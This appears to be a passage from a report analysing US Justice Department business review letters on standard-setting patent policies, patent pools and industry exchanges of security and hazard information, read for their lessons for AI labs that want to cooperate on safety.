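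A broad description can lengthen the review, though, because staff have to consider everything the rule might allow and may ask more questions. The Division could also decide that it does not know enough to state its intentions. Even with a well-drafted rule, the labs would have to tell the Division about some changes, such as a decision halfway through the review to let their product managers see the test results. The 90 days might then start again, since staff would no longer have all the information they needed.

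Urgent warnings are the hardest to fit into this timetable. If one lab discovers that a simple trick defeats the safeguards on everyone's models, it will want to tell the others that day, but no review in the table took less than four months. Labs that want a letter to cover such warnings have to request it well before a warning is needed.

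## What have letters on standards and patent policies allowed?

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different companies work together. A laptop can connect to another company's Wi-Fi router, for example, because both follow a specification that IEEE publishes. The companies that write a standard often compete to sell products built on it, so they are agreeing with competitors on part of what they will all sell. Once the market adopts their design, the designs they rejected usually stop competing with it.

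Standards generally benefit buyers by letting them mix products from several sellers. But companies can also use a standard against a rival. In *Response To VMEbus International Trade Association (VITA)'s Request For Business Review Letter*, which he signed as head of the Division, Barnett (2006) recalled two such cases that reached the Supreme Court. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), members of an engineering society interpreted a boiler safety code so they could tell customers that a competitor's device violated it, although it complied. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, stacked a vote to keep equally good plastic conduit out of buildings.

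After these cases, many standards bodies banned anything at their meetings that might create antitrust liability, including talk about the terms of patent licences. The bans made it harder for rivals to collude over royalties, but also left engineers to choose between designs without knowing what each would cost.

### Essential patents and hold-up

A standard-essential patent is one that a company must use to follow a technical standard. The owner usually promises the standards body that it will license the patent on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, known as RAND (or FRAND, with "fair" added). The promise does not normally include a price, so the owner and a company that needs a license can later disagree about what is reasonable.

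Suppose a group of manufacturers is choosing between two connectors for circuit boards. One is free, and the other is patented but saves them $2 per board. Before they choose, the patent owner can charge at most $2 per board, because above that they would choose the free connector. They choose the patented one, write it into the standard and retool their factories. Switching to the free connector would now cost them $30 per board on top of losing the $2 saving, so the owner can charge up to $32. The invention is still worth only $2, and the other $30 comes from the manufacturers' decision to standardise on it. Using that decision to demand more than $2 is called hold-up.

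The Department of Justice cited two 2013 court decisions as evidence that the problem is real. In one, the owner of 19 patents asked for $16.17 per tablet computer, and the court awarded less than 10 cents. In the other, Motorola first demanded $6 to $8 for each Xbox that Microsoft sold, and the court set a rate of about 3.5 cents. Each demand was at least 169 times the rate the court set. But these were demands, so they don't show how much manufacturers overpay in licences that never reach a court.

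The manufacturers in the example could protect themselves by bargaining with the patent owner together before they choose. But they are competitors, and they might agree to offer no more than 10 cents for a connector worth $2. Inventors who expected such offers would have less reason to invent connectors. A standards body that wants to prevent hold-up must therefore avoid turning its members into a buyers' cartel. The Division had to consider both risks when VITA and IEEE asked about their patent policies.

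### VITA in 2006: mandatory disclosure

VITA's members make and use rugged computers that go inside other equipment, such as ultrasound machines and military radar. VITA already required RAND promises, but told the Division that they had not worked. Several companies, including two members that had made the promise, had claimed essential patents and demanded far more than anyone expected. VITA persuaded those two to back down by finding earlier inventions that would have invalidated their patents, but doing so was costly and delayed the standards. In another case, the patent owner's terms made a standard commercially unworkable.

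Under the new policy, everyone in a working group had to make a reasonable search for their company's patents that might become essential to the standard. They had to disclose these patents and declare the highest royalty and most restrictive other terms the company would ask for. The company that proposed the standard had to do this before the group formed. The rest had sixty days afterwards, and everyone had to declare again within fifteen days of the draft's publication. A company could later offer better terms but not worse ones. If it hid a patent it knew about, it had to license it for free to anyone who used the standard. VITA described the aim as eliminating "patent ambush", in which an owner reveals a patent too late for the group to avoid it.

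Barnett's main concern was that manufacturers might use the declarations to push royalties down together. He was reassured because the policy banned any negotiation or discussion of specific licence terms at VITA's meetings. Each owner would set its own ceiling, and each manufacturer would negotiate its own licence below it. He also expected the policy to introduce competition, because an owner who wanted its design in the standard would have a reason to declare a low maximum. In the connector example, an owner asking for $1.50 would have an advantage over one asking for $2, and the group would know both figures before it chose.

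According to the law firm Willkie's client memorandum *Antitrust Division Endorses Ex Ante Disclosure of Maximum Royalty Rate* (2006), this was the first time the Division had endorsed the disclosure of maximum royalties in standard setting. Barnett assessed the policy under the rule of reason, but warned that it would still be a per se violation for members to use the declarations as a cover for fixing the prices of their own products, or for patent owners to rig the declarations by agreeing on what each would ask for.

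Two of Barnett's footnotes matter to anyone who wants to copy the policy. In one, he wrote that the Division would probably have applied the rule of reason even if VITA had allowed members to negotiate jointly, because joint bargaining can help competition. The ban on joint negotiation made VITA's case easier, but the Division did not treat it as a legal requirement. In the other, he noted that the letter did not cover conversations outside VITA's meetings because the policy did not deal with them. The letter would therefore not protect engineers who followed the rule in meetings but discussed royalties over dinner.

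### IEEE in 2007: optional disclosure

IEEE wanted similar benefits without forcing anyone to disclose a price. When a working group thought a company might hold an essential patent, the company would have five choices:

1. make no promise about licensing;
2. state that it knew of no essential patents of its own;
3. promise not to enforce its patents against anyone using the standard;
4. promise to license on RAND terms, with or without a fee;
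5. promise RAND terms and add details, such as a maximum fee or a sample licence.

A patent owner could not withdraw a promise, and the promise bound anyone who later bought the patent. Otherwise, an owner could have promised a low royalty and then sold the patent to a company that had promised nothing. If an owner made several alternative promises about the same patent, each licensee could choose among them.

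IEEE let its members discuss more than VITA did. They still could not discuss specific licence terms or the prices of their products, but they could compare the overall costs of competing designs, including the relative cost of licensing them. The Department of Justice said these discussions could, in some circumstances, turn into joint negotiation. It gave no view on joint negotiation because IEEE had not asked for one.

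The Division thought that optional disclosure could produce benefits similar to VITA's, because patent owners might still compete to offer the most attractive terms. It also recognised a risk that, under either policy, owners who disliked disclosing their terms might stop taking part. It suggested that standards bodies experiment and compete over how much they ask of patent owners, rather than recommending one policy to all of them.

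Almost no patent owners volunteered a price. By the time IEEE returned to the Division in 2014, they had submitted about forty assurances under the new policy, and only two included the owner's most restrictive terms. The Division had written only that owners "may compete" in this way, so it was not strictly wrong, but little of the competition it hoped for had appeared. In hindsight, this is unsurprising, because an owner that names a ceiling gives up the chance to ask for more later, and gains little if the group will accept a vague promise from everyone else.

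### IEEE in 2015: injunctions and reasonable rates

IEEE responded by defining what its members had to promise. According to Essential Patent Blog's *U.S. Dept. of Justice issues business review letter giving green light* (2015), IEEE asked for a letter because some people who commented on its drafts had raised antitrust concerns, including that the new definition of a reasonable rate could amount to "buyer-side price-fixing." The update made four main changes for patent owners that gave a RAND promise:

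- **Injunctions:** An owner could not ask a court to block a manufacturer's products unless the manufacturer refused to take part in litigation over the licence or to comply with the result, including a first appeal.
- **Reasonable rate:** The rate had to exclude any value that the patent gained from being in the standard.
- **Who gets a licence:** An owner had to license companies at every level of production, so it could not license phone makers and refuse the companies that make their chips.
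- **Licences in return:** An owner could demand a licence to the other company's essential patents for the same standard, but not to its other patents.

In the connector example, the second change would limit a reasonable rate to $2, whatever it cost manufacturers to switch. IEEE also recommended considering three other factors. One was the value that the invention adds to the smallest saleable product that uses it. The choice of product can make a large difference when royalties are a percentage of the price, since one percent of a $5 chip is 5 cents and one percent of a $500 phone is $5. The other two factors were the value of all the other essential patents in the product, and existing licences that the owner had not obtained by threatening an injunction.

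Patent owners objected first to how IEEE had made the policy. They argued that companies wanting lower royalties had taken over the process, particularly the committee that wrote the drafts. The Division took this seriously and cited *Allied Tube*, but it was satisfied that opponents had been able to make their case. The committee had published four drafts and received 680 comments. The patent committee then approved the final draft by 3 votes to 2, the standards board by 14 to 5 and the board of governors by 9 to 3. IEEE's board of directors still had to vote when the Division issued its letter, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *IEEE Approves Updated Patent Policy for Standard Essential Patents* dates IEEE's approval to February 8, six days later.

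This answer is only partly convincing. Being able to comment on the text does not guarantee influence over it, and the patent committee split three to two. Hoffinger (2015) pointed out in *The 2015 DOJ IEEE Business Review Letter* that many IEEE members work for consumer electronics companies and their suppliers, the sort of companies that pay these royalties. The Division relied partly on the voters' legal duty to act in IEEE's interests, but that duty helps less if they sincerely believe that what suits their employers also suits IEEE.

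The second objection was that the policy let buyers agree on prices. The Division replied that IEEE was not setting any royalty, because each patent owner and manufacturer would still negotiate their own rate. It added that the new rules broadly followed the existing trend in US court decisions. It also said that an owner who disliked the rules could refuse to give an assurance and still take part in IEEE's work, or could go to another standards body.

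Hoffinger complained that the Division had said little or nothing about decades of antitrust law on buyers who coordinate prices, or about the evidence patent owners had submitted. He had a point about the law, since the Division discussed many patent cases in its letter but no case about a buyers' cartel. It did consider the harm such a cartel would cause by lowering royalties and so discouraging invention, and concluded that this harm was unlikely.

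The weakest part of the Division's reply is its point that patent owners are free to leave. IEEE considers missing assurances when it decides whether to approve a standard, so an owner that refuses to give one may have its technology left out. And an owner whose invention is useful only for Wi-Fi would struggle to find another standards body that could use it.

The third objection came from patent owners, who feared that without the threat of an injunction, manufacturers would delay, paying nothing until they had lost a lawsuit over each patent. The Division answered that lawsuits are expensive for both sides and that a court might award more than the owner had offered to accept. Courts could also make a stalling manufacturer post a bond, and after an owner won one case, other manufacturers would be more willing to pay. These incentives probably work better for an owner that can afford the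 first lawsuit than for a small company with a few patents.

The Division acknowledged that the limits on injunctions were stricter than the government's own recent guidance, but noted that the government does not dictate patent policy to private standards bodies. It wrote that its role was not to decide whether IEEE had chosen the right policy for itself. Hollman called the changes "drastic" because companies had previously negotiated such terms themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Justice Department Will Not Challenge Revised IEEE Standards Patent Policy* (2015) described the update as generally eroding patent owners' interests in favour of the companies that use their patents.

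Both descriptions can be accurate without making the Division wrong. A policy can move money from patent owners to manufacturers without harming competition, for instance if the owners had been collecting the extra $30 in the connector example. It becomes an antitrust problem if it pushes royalties below what the inventions are worth and people invent less as a result. This effect is hard to measure even years later, and the Division had to predict it. The letter was the most hotly debated topic at a conference on patents and antitrust that April, according to Mintz's *DOJ Guidance on IEEE Letter Hotly Debated*. In 2020 the Division called the analysis "outdated", according to MLex's *IEEE 2015 letter 'widely misconstrued,' DOJ says*.

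### GSMA in 2019: who controls the vote

In the IEEE review, the Division had mainly considered whether opponents could voice objections. When it reviewed GSMA, the mobile phone industry body, it examined much more closely whether opponents could block decisions. GSMA represents more than 750 mobile network operators and over 350 other companies, such as phone manufacturers, but only operators can be full members.

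The dispute concerned eSIMs, which let customers join a new network by downloading an operator's profile instead of inserting a new SIM card. This makes it easier to switch operators, so operators have to compete harder to keep customers. GSMA nevertheless wrote what became the dominant eSIM standard, and *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter to the GSMA* describes a nearly two-year investigation into how it did so.

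Delrahim explained how operators had controlled the process. A committee of operators only decided what the standard had to do, and other companies then helped work out the technical details. All participants voted on the result by simple majority, but a committee of operators had the final say. In one internal message, a GSMA executive assured an American operator that "we will always support members first". Another listed restrictions in the standard that would have had little chance of approval in any other forum.

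Delrahim was especially concerned about three features of the standard:

- Every compliant phone had to let an operator lock it to its own network.
- The user had to approve each change of profile, so a phone could not switch automatically to a cheaper network or a stronger signal.
- A phone could use only one profile at a time, so a customer could not keep a work number and a personal number active on two networks.

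He accepted that there were technical obstacles to using two profiles at once, but thought the ban would discourage anyone from solving them. He also described how North American operators, after losing a vote on making a stronger lock mandatory, started a separate process in their regional group, with only operators taking part, to impose it in North America anyway.

Manufacturers had little choice but to follow the standard. Operators sell most smartphones in the United States, and an operator-controlled testing body had required its members to boycott phones it had not certified. The testing body dropped that rule after the Division raised concerns.

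GSMA replaced the whole procedure. Under the new rules, one group writes a standard and another approves it, and companies that are not operators can join both. Operators may hold only one of the two leading posts in each group. The group that writes the standard must try to reach consensus, and if it can't, a proposal needs 71 percent of the vote. In the group that approves it, the standard needs a majority of the operators and a majority of the other companies.

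The second vote protects the other companies more reliably than the first. If GSMA's whole membership voted in the first group, operators would have about 68 percent of the vote, just short of the 71 percent threshold. But only companies that join the group can vote, so operators could exceed the threshold if enough of them joined. Operators cannot win the second vote just by outnumbering the others. If twenty operators vote for a standard and three of the five other companies vote against it, the standard fails. Any body in which one group outnumbers the rest could copy this rule, including one that writes tests for AI models.

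The new rules also require anyone who votes no to explain why, so the others know what they would have to change. Members can appeal to an independent panel about any stage of the process, not just the final vote. Operators cannot quietly restore the old system, because changing the procedure requires the same two majorities in the second group.

Delrahim thought these rules protected well enough against self-dealing if GSMA followed them. But he said only that the Division would not challenge a future standard "based solely on the process" that produced it, so it could still challenge the standard's content. He added that the Division would watch whether the next version kept the three features mandatory. The letter also did not protect agreements that members made outside the process.

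GSMA called the letter "conclusive that the agency found no violation of antitrust laws," according to Next TV's *Justice Ends GSMA eSIM Standards Investigation*. The Division did not announce a lawsuit over the old standard. But Delrahim had called the old process "deeply flawed" and written at length about how it might have harmed competition, and his statement of enforcement intention covered only the new procedure. GSMA adopted that procedure the same day, according to the date on its *Procedures for Industry Specifications* (2019).

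### Patent pools: MPEG-2 and Avanci

A product that uses hundreds of patents can become too expensive to make even if every patent owner asks for a modest royalty, a problem called royalty stacking. If a hundred owners each want one percent of the price, nothing is left for the manufacturer. A patent pool can reduce royalty stacking by offering a licence that covers many owners' patents at one price.

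A pool can also be a cartel if it combines patents that would otherwise compete. Suppose two companies own patents on different connectors, and a manufacturer needs only one of them. The companies would compete on price, but a pool that charges a single price for both patents ends that competition. If the manufacturer needs both patents, the owners were never competing, so a pool does much less harm. This is why pools pay experts to check which patents are essential.

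The Division considered such a pool in 1997, when Columbia University and eight companies wanted to license patents for MPEG-2, a standard for compressing digital video. According to the Department of Justice, the pool's founders had sponsored a public search for essential patents, run by an independent expert who worked with an assistant to review some 8,000 patent abstracts and 800 US patents. Quimbee's *Patents for MPEG-2 Technology*, a summary for law students, adds that an expert would keep reviewing the pool so that it contained only essential patents. The owners could also license their patents separately, and manufacturers were free to develop competing technology. The Division did not intend to challenge the pool.

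Avanci's 5G patent pool for vehicles followed much the same model in 2020, on a larger scale. One study estimated that if all the members of Avanci's existing 4G pool joined, the new pool would hold about 43 percent of the patents that companies had declared essential to 5G. The Department of Justice consulted patent owners and potential licensees before concluding that the pool was, on balance, unlikely to harm competition. It counted the pool as "proposed" conduct even though Avanci was already running the 4G pool, partly because nobody could yet license 5G patents through Avanci. A company already running a collaboration may therefore be able to request a review of a new version, provided it differs in substance from the existing one.

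The independent examiners are a weaker safeguard than they appear. Avanci screens them for conflicts of interest, but they don't check whether a patent is valid. A company can join once an examiner has found one of its patents essential, and the pool's licence then covers all its essential patents, including those no examiner has reviewed. The unexamined patents don't count towards the owner's share of the royalties, so owners have a financial reason to submit more for review, up to a cap.

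The rules on confidential information matter because an owner's share of Avanci's royalties depends partly on what it earns from licensing its patents elsewhere, which its competitors would like to know. Avanci, which owns no patents, collects this information but may not pass it to the other owners. Only employees who need it for their work can see it, and they must sign confidentiality agreements.

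Owners can still license their patents individually, and carmakers can go to them directly if they don't like Avanci's price. If a carmaker does both, the owner has to make sure the carmaker doesn't pay twice. But owners generally may not join a second pool for the same products while they belong to Avanci's. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Business Review Letter* counts their freedom to form pools at other levels of the supply chain, such as one for car parts makers, as a safeguard. A carmaker's real alternative to Avanci's pool is therefore to negotiate with the owners one at a time, which is the work the pool was meant to avoid.

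In *Avanci Business Review Letter* (2022), 28 former enforcement officials, professors and public interest advocates argued that the Division had relied on questionable assumptions in its letter, and that the pool and its members had reason to act together against carmakers. Senator Graham had worried in 2020 that the letter "was unnecessary", Managing IP reported in *Lindsey Graham was 'concerned' by Avanci patent pool*.

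### Conditions that recur

No letter lists what a standards body or a patent pool must do, but the Division found some of the same things reassuring each time:

- **Companies still make their own deals.** VITA and IEEE left each royalty to the patent owner and the manufacturer, and both pools let owners license separately.
- **Rivals don't share sensitive terms.** VITA and IEEE banned discussion of specific licence terms at meetings, and Avanci kept each owner's figures from the others.
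- **Someone independent settles disputes.** The pools used outside experts and GSMA created an appeals panel. VITA had an arbitration panel that could not include anyone from a company in the working group, although VITA's executive director made the final decision.
- **Opponents have some power.** They could comment and vote at IEEE, and at GSMA they could block a standard if most of the non-operators agreed with them.

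These safeguards are not all strict requirements. Barnett's footnote shows that joint negotiation might have survived a review, and the 2015 letter shows that the Division could accept a policy that many patent owners opposed. But an applicant without one of them would probably have to explain what protects competition instead.

None of these letters is an approval in the strict sense, but they differ in how much the Division liked the plan and in what it left undecided:

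| Letter | The Division's opinion of the plan | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| VITA, 2006 | A sensible policy that should preserve competition | Conversations outside VITA's meetings |
| IEEE, 2007 | A sensible policy with possible benefits like VITA's | Joint negotiation of licence terms |
| IEEE, 2015 | Benefits probably outweigh any harm, but no view on whether the policy is right for IEEE | Assurances that patent owners had already given |
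| GSMA, 2019 | Potentially a significant improvement, but unproven | The content of GSMA's standards, and agreements outside the process |

People outside the Division often miss these differences. In *EE Times*, for instance, Leopold called the 2007 letter a "legal opinion", but business review letters are not legal opinions. Lawyers drafting a new request can use Barnett's argument that disclosure makes patent owners compete. The GSMA letter is much less useful for defending the content of a standard, because Delrahim cleared only the process GSMA would use to write it.

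## What have letters on sharing security and hazard information allowed?

Several groups have also asked the Division about sharing information about security threats and other hazards, and it has generally answered that it did not intend to sue. Its main concern, that competitors might learn one another's commercial secrets, hardly changed between 1998 and 2014.

### The electric-power programme of 2000

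The Electric Power Research Institute is a nonprofit that works on technical problems in the energy industry. By the late 1990s, power companies depended heavily on computers and had connected many of them to suppliers, customers and rivals. A presidential commission concluded in 1997 that sharing information was the quickest way to protect such industries from computer attacks. The institute designed an information-sharing programme and asked the Division to review it. In its letter of October 2, 2000, the Department of Justice wrote that it was "not presently inclined" to take action.

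The institute would run the programme. Any company that directly generated, produced, transmitted or distributed energy could join on the same terms. Companies indirectly involved in the supply system could become associate members, and vendors of equipment, information systems and security services could become affiliates.

Members would exchange advice on good practice, such as how to look for weaknesses in a network, stop an intruder and restore service after an attack. They would also report weaknesses they found in particular products, together with test results, possible fixes and any problems with those fixes. The manufacturer would see the reports about its own product and could respond, and all members would usually see the response.

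The institute promised to keep several things out of the exchange:

- the specific prices of equipment and computer systems;
- any company's own prices, capacity or future plans;
- discussions or negotiations among vendors about a participant or a group of participants;
- recommendations for or against any vendor's products, whether from the institute or from a member.

Some of these bans protect the people who buy electricity. Suppose a generating company reports a flaw in its control software and adds that its largest plant will shut down for the first two weeks of July to install a fix. Rivals who know the date can hold back some of their own power during those weeks and wait for the price to rise. The company could share the flaw as security information, but it would have to leave out the date because that is a future plan about capacity.

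The ban on recommendations protects the vendors. Suppose ten power companies learn that one manufacturer's controllers are easy to break into. Each company may decide on its own to buy from someone else because the product is bad, but if the ten agree to stop buying, they have organised a boycott. The manufacturer loses the same customers either way, so outsiders may struggle to tell which happened. Under the institute's rules, members would share the facts about the controllers, and each would decide alone what to buy.

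In about a paragraph, the Division reasoned that if members discussed only physical and computer security, the bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation "should be sufficient to avoid any threats to competition". It added that the exchange might help competition if security became cheaper and consumers got some of the savings. It relied on the content of the information and did not discuss market shares or how many companies might join.

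One part of the plan doesn't fit this reasoning well. The institute thought members might eventually write common security requirements for future equipment and send them to vendors. That comes close to discussing future products, which the Division understood the institute to have banned. The Division may have seen a difference between buyers describing the protection they need and vendors telling one another what they are developing, but it didn't explain.

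### The year-2000 letters

Much of the institute's plan follows a letter from two years earlier. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on January 1, 2000 they might have read "00" as 1900. The Securities Industry Association, whose nearly 800 members included investment banks and brokers, wanted to find out which products would fail. It planned to survey about 35 important software vendors and data providers, and its members would exchange test results and fixes. Regulators, stock exchanges and clearing companies could also see the information.

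The Department of Justice looked separately at competition among the securities firms and among their vendors. The firms would not disclose prices or customer information, and each would choose its own contractors. Sharing test results could conceivably affect rivalry among vendors, but the Department thought vendors were more likely to advertise such information than to keep it secret. The association would describe products in neutral terms, and a vendor that wanted to respond would see only the results for its own products.

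The association argued that its members had to cooperate because nobody had time to test every product, skilled programmers were scarce, and a few firms that could not complete their trades could cause trouble for all the others. The Division found this plausible and said that the exchange might even be necessary to avoid serious disruption. It added that the exchange could help competition even if it only reduced costs or sped up the repairs. Later applicants can use this point, since it is far easier to show that sharing saves money than to show that a disaster would follow without it.

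The National Association of Manufacturers, which had nearly 14,000 members, proposed a much looser arrangement. It was building a public web directory with links to what each company had published about its own readiness for 2000. The association would not control who read the information or passed it on. It also wanted to encourage companies to exchange information directly, but did not propose to supervise those exchanges.

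In its August 1998 reply, the Department of Justice again had no current intention to sue, but it said it would be concerned if companies used a year-2000 programme as cover to exchange prices, agree not to compete for particular business or agree not to deal with certain suppliers. The Department observed that none of this was necessary to a "good faith" effort to fix the computers. Asking whether conduct is necessary to the repair is also useful for other hazards. If engineers can fix a problem without knowing a competitor's prices, the companies will find it hard to explain why they shared prices.

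The Division answered both requests unusually quickly. *Request for Expedited Business Review Clearance* (Bell, 1998), written by the securities firms' lawyer, is dated June 12, and the Division answered 19 days later, on July 1. The manufacturers' request, which the Department of Justice published, is dated July 10, and they waited 35 days. The fastest of the four standards and patent reviews took 125 days. The subject was narrow, the President had set up a council to encourage such work, and the deadline of January 1, 2000 was fixed. An applicant with a less obvious deadline probably can't count on an answer within three weeks.

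Even a quick letter protects only the companies that asked for it. In October 1998, Congress gave everyone broader protection in the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. As FindLaw explains, the Act exempted conduct from the antitrust laws if its sole purpose was to prevent or correct year-2000 failures, or to share information that would help. The exemption lasted until July 2001 and did not cover boycotts, dividing up markets, or fixing prices or output. The Division had warned the manufacturers about much of the same conduct two months earlier. Unlike a letter, the exemption also bound courts and private plaintiffs.

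### The 2014 policy statement

In the spring of 2014, the institute's letter was still the Division's only review of a cybersecurity exchange. Some companies hesitated to share warnings with competitors because their advisers had told them this could raise antitrust concerns. On April 10, the Department and the FTC issued their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* to reassure them, writing that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind.

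The agencies explained how they would apply the rule of reason:

1. **Purpose:** Companies share threat information almost entirely to protect their networks, which is valuable.
2. **Content:** The information is usually very technical, unlike prices, output or business plans.
3. **Effect:** Information of this kind is unlikely to make companies more able or more willing to raise prices or to reduce output, quality, service or innovation.

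The second step is the most important. One of the agencies' examples is a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malicious software. If a bank finds a new virus and sends the signature to a rival bank, the rival can block the virus but learns nothing about what the first bank charges for mortgages or how much it plans to lend. The signature therefore doesn't help the two banks coordinate prices or lending.

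The agencies' other main example was the source address of an attack that floods a website with traffic. These are easy cases, but the agencies also counted incident reports as threat information, and a report can reveal much more than a signature. If the bank writes that the virus will keep its mortgage department closed for another week, its rival learns that it will face less competition until then.

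The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission treated the electric-power letter as proof that their analysis worked in practice, and called its reasoning "very current" after more than thirteen years. They summarized the letter as covering a proposal to exchange real-time information about attacks, but the institute had written only that its programme "eventually may include" this. The agencies' broad reading helps companies because warnings are most useful in the first few hours. However, the Division did not examine a working real-time exchange when it reviewed the institute's plan.

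The usual advice on exchanging data is much stricter. Venable recommends that trade associations collect figures at least three months old from at least five companies, with no company contributing more than 25 percent of the total, and that they publish only aggregate figures and name no participants. In 2003 the Woodwork Institute of California received a favourable answer for a similar survey, according to the Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews, 2002-2007*. An independent third party would collect cost data, wait until it was more than three months old, and combine it so that nobody could identify a company's figures.

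A good security warning fails nearly all of these tests. It may describe an attack that happened this morning at a single company, and it is useless without the details. The safeguards that make a cost survey acceptable therefore can't protect an exchange of warnings, which has to rely on keeping commercial information out. This is also why the agencies could be relaxed about fresh warnings in 2014, even though the Division insisted in 2026 that old, aggregated data can do harm. Old prices may still help rivals coordinate, whereas a new virus signature contains no information about prices.

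The agencies called the analysis "intensely fact-driven" and warned that companies could still face antitrust problems if they used an exchange as cover for fixing prices or dividing up markets. They approved of "properly designed" sharing but did not describe a design that would always be safe. Fagan and Dantiki, two lawyers who analysed the statement at the time, pointed out that it gave nobody antitrust immunity.

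The agencies' statement also discussed only the sharing of information, not what companies might do with it. For example, it offers no assurance to five banks that learn a software supplier has been careless and agree with each other to stop using it.

The statement took much of its framework from the 2000 guidelines on competitor collaborations and cited the healthcare statements in support. The agencies have since withdrawn both, which also weakens the basis for the statement, and in 2026 the Division talked of updating it. The argument about technical information doesn't depend on either document, though, because the Division had already reached the same conclusion about the power companies in a letter that cited neither.

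### TruSTAR

On October 2, 2014, six months after the statement, the Division applied it to a request from CyberPoint, which sold security products and services to businesses and governments. CyberPoint wanted to run an exchange called TruSTAR, where companies in many industries could report attacks anonymously.

To join, a company needed an identification number from the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet and had to be in good standing with federal, state and local government. It also had to meet minimum technical criteria, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies' Joint Policy Statements* (2014). These conditions would keep out impostors but not ordinary competitors. Fagan and Dantiki add that all members in the same industry would be treated equally.

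Members would submit incident reports describing the attackers, their targets, the circumstances and possible remedies. They could also discuss the reports in an online forum, again anonymously. Before taking part, each member had to promise not to share competitively sensitive information, such as prices, costs or output, and not to attempt "price or other coordination." That phrase would presumably also cover an agreement to boycott a vendor.

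The Division took into account that the exchange was meant to protect members' networks, that the reports would be very technical, and that everyone would have promised to leave out sensitive information. It concluded that the exchange was unlikely to help competitors coordinate on prices or anything else, and that consumers would probably benefit from cheaper and more efficient security.

A nonprofit from their own industry organised the power companies' exchange. CyberPoint was a private company that wanted to sell a service, and the Division did not treat this as a problem. An outside company may be a safer organiser, because it doesn't compete with the members and gains nothing from higher prices in their industries. But its revenue depends on keeping its members, so it may be reluctant to discipline a large one.

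Companies wanted anonymity mainly because they did not want others to know they had been attacked. When TruSTAR launched in April 2015, its chief operating officer told AIwire (2015) that its software would remove identifying details from each report, which the member would then review and submit. Nobody, including TruSTAR, would know which member had sent the report, only which sector it came from. SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that TruSTAR also vetted applicants with a credit check and kept vetting members after they joined.

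Anonymity makes collusion harder in one respect, because companies that fix prices need to know whether each of them is keeping to the agreement, and they can't learn that from unsigned reports. But anonymity also makes the rules harder to enforce. If a member posts next month's prices in a report, TruSTAR might be able to delete the post, but by its own account it couldn't find out whom to expel. Anonymity would also be a weaker safeguard for companies in a concentrated industry than for banks or retailers, because in a sector with only three or four members, the others might guess who had written a report.

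### The 2015 Act

Congress followed the agencies' reassurance with legislation, as it had after the year-2000 letters. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not violate the antitrust laws when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures or help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The Act does not permit them to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts, or to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or future competitive plans.

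The exemption protects a company that wants to send a virus signature to a rival much better than a letter does. The company doesn't have to make a request first, and customers cannot win damages over an exchange that falls within the exemption.

The exemption has two limits. Congress originally set the Act to expire at the end of September 2025, so a company that relies on it now has to check that it is still in force. The exemption also covers only cybersecurity. A report that an AI model gave someone dangerous advice, for example, may not describe a cybersecurity threat. Companies that want to share information about other hazards have to rely on the ordinary rule of reason or ask for a business review letter.

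### Hazards outside computing

The argument about technical data does not help much when the hazard itself involves commercial information. The Fair Factories Clearinghouse faced this problem in 2006, when it wanted to run a database of factory inspections so that clothing companies and other buyers could find out whether their suppliers were running sweatshops. A factory typically supplies several companies, so without a database each might pay to inspect the same factory. Members could choose whether to contribute their reports.

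The Department of Justice identified two concerns in its answer of June 19, 2006. Inspectors looking for sweatshops need to know workers' wages and hours, but competing factories could use the same figures to coordinate on wages or estimate one another's costs. The companies buying from the factories could also use the database to act together against a factory.

The Clearinghouse dealt with the first by showing factories wages and hours only in aggregate form, so a factory could compare itself with the average but not look up a particular competitor. On the second, the Division thought it unlikely that creating the database would "by itself" lead the buyers to collude. It also expected some savings, and it had no current intention to challenge the plan. But the words "by itself" limit that conclusion, so the letter would have offered little assurance if the buyers had met to discuss the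 worst factories and agreed to stop ordering from them.

The Division had considered meetings about sweatshops ten years earlier. The Apparel Industry Partnership brought clothing and footwear companies together with labour, consumer and human rights organisations to discuss how to assure shoppers that products were made in decent conditions. The companies promised not to reveal sensitive information, to have lawyers at every meeting, and to keep written agendas and minutes.

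The Department of Justice thought the risk should be small, but added the condition that the partnership not put direct competitors together in small working groups, where people are likely to go into more detail than they would in front of everyone. An AI safety group, or any other group that divides its work among committees, could easily adopt the same rule. But it would have to find enough outsiders to fill the committees, which may be difficult if most of the experts work for the competitors.

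In 1997 the Division also reviewed a plan by the National Elevator Industry, a trade association that included nearly all the major American escalator makers. The association wanted a safety standard that measured the risk of a passenger getting caught between a moving step and the panel beside it. An independent consultant would develop the idea after talking to members and outsiders, and members would not exchange prices or output figures. The Division had no present intention to challenge the work, provided that it did not involve sensitive information and was not designed to disadvantage non-members. It gave no opinion on the standard because nobody had written it yet, so the letter did not clear whatever standard the work produced.

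The Worker Rights Consortium, which monitors factories that make clothing with college logos, later proposed much more than an exchange of information. According to the letter from the Department of Justice (2011), companies with licences to sell the clothing would have to buy a set percentage of it from approved factories, sign contracts of at least three years with each factory, and label the clothing with information about working conditions. The Division did not intend to challenge this plan either. So an exchange is easier to defend without joint commitments, but a plan with a social aim can include some and still get a favourable letter.

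### Conditions for exchanging information

The year-2000, electric-power, Fair Factories and TruSTAR exchanges had different organisers and covered different hazards. Only some of the conditions below appear in all five, but each appears in at least two:

| Condition | What it guards against | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Members share information only about the hazard | Using safety as cover for other business | All five exchanges |
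| Members do not learn rivals' prices, costs, output or future plans | Coordination on prices or output | The securities firms, power companies and TruSTAR barred such information in varying detail. The Division warned the manufacturers against exchanging it, and Fair Factories showed factories only aggregate wages and hours |
| Nobody recommends for or against a vendor | Boycotts | The securities firms and power companies. The Division warned the manufacturers against agreeing not to deal with suppliers |
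| Each company decides for itself how to use the information | Joint decisions about purchases or products | The securities firms, manufacturers and power companies |
| Competitors can take part on equal terms | Leaving a rival exposed to a hazard that others know about | The securities firms, manufacturers, power companies and TruSTAR |
| Vendors can respond to reports about their products | Unfair damage to a vendor's sales | The securities firms, manufacturers and power companies |

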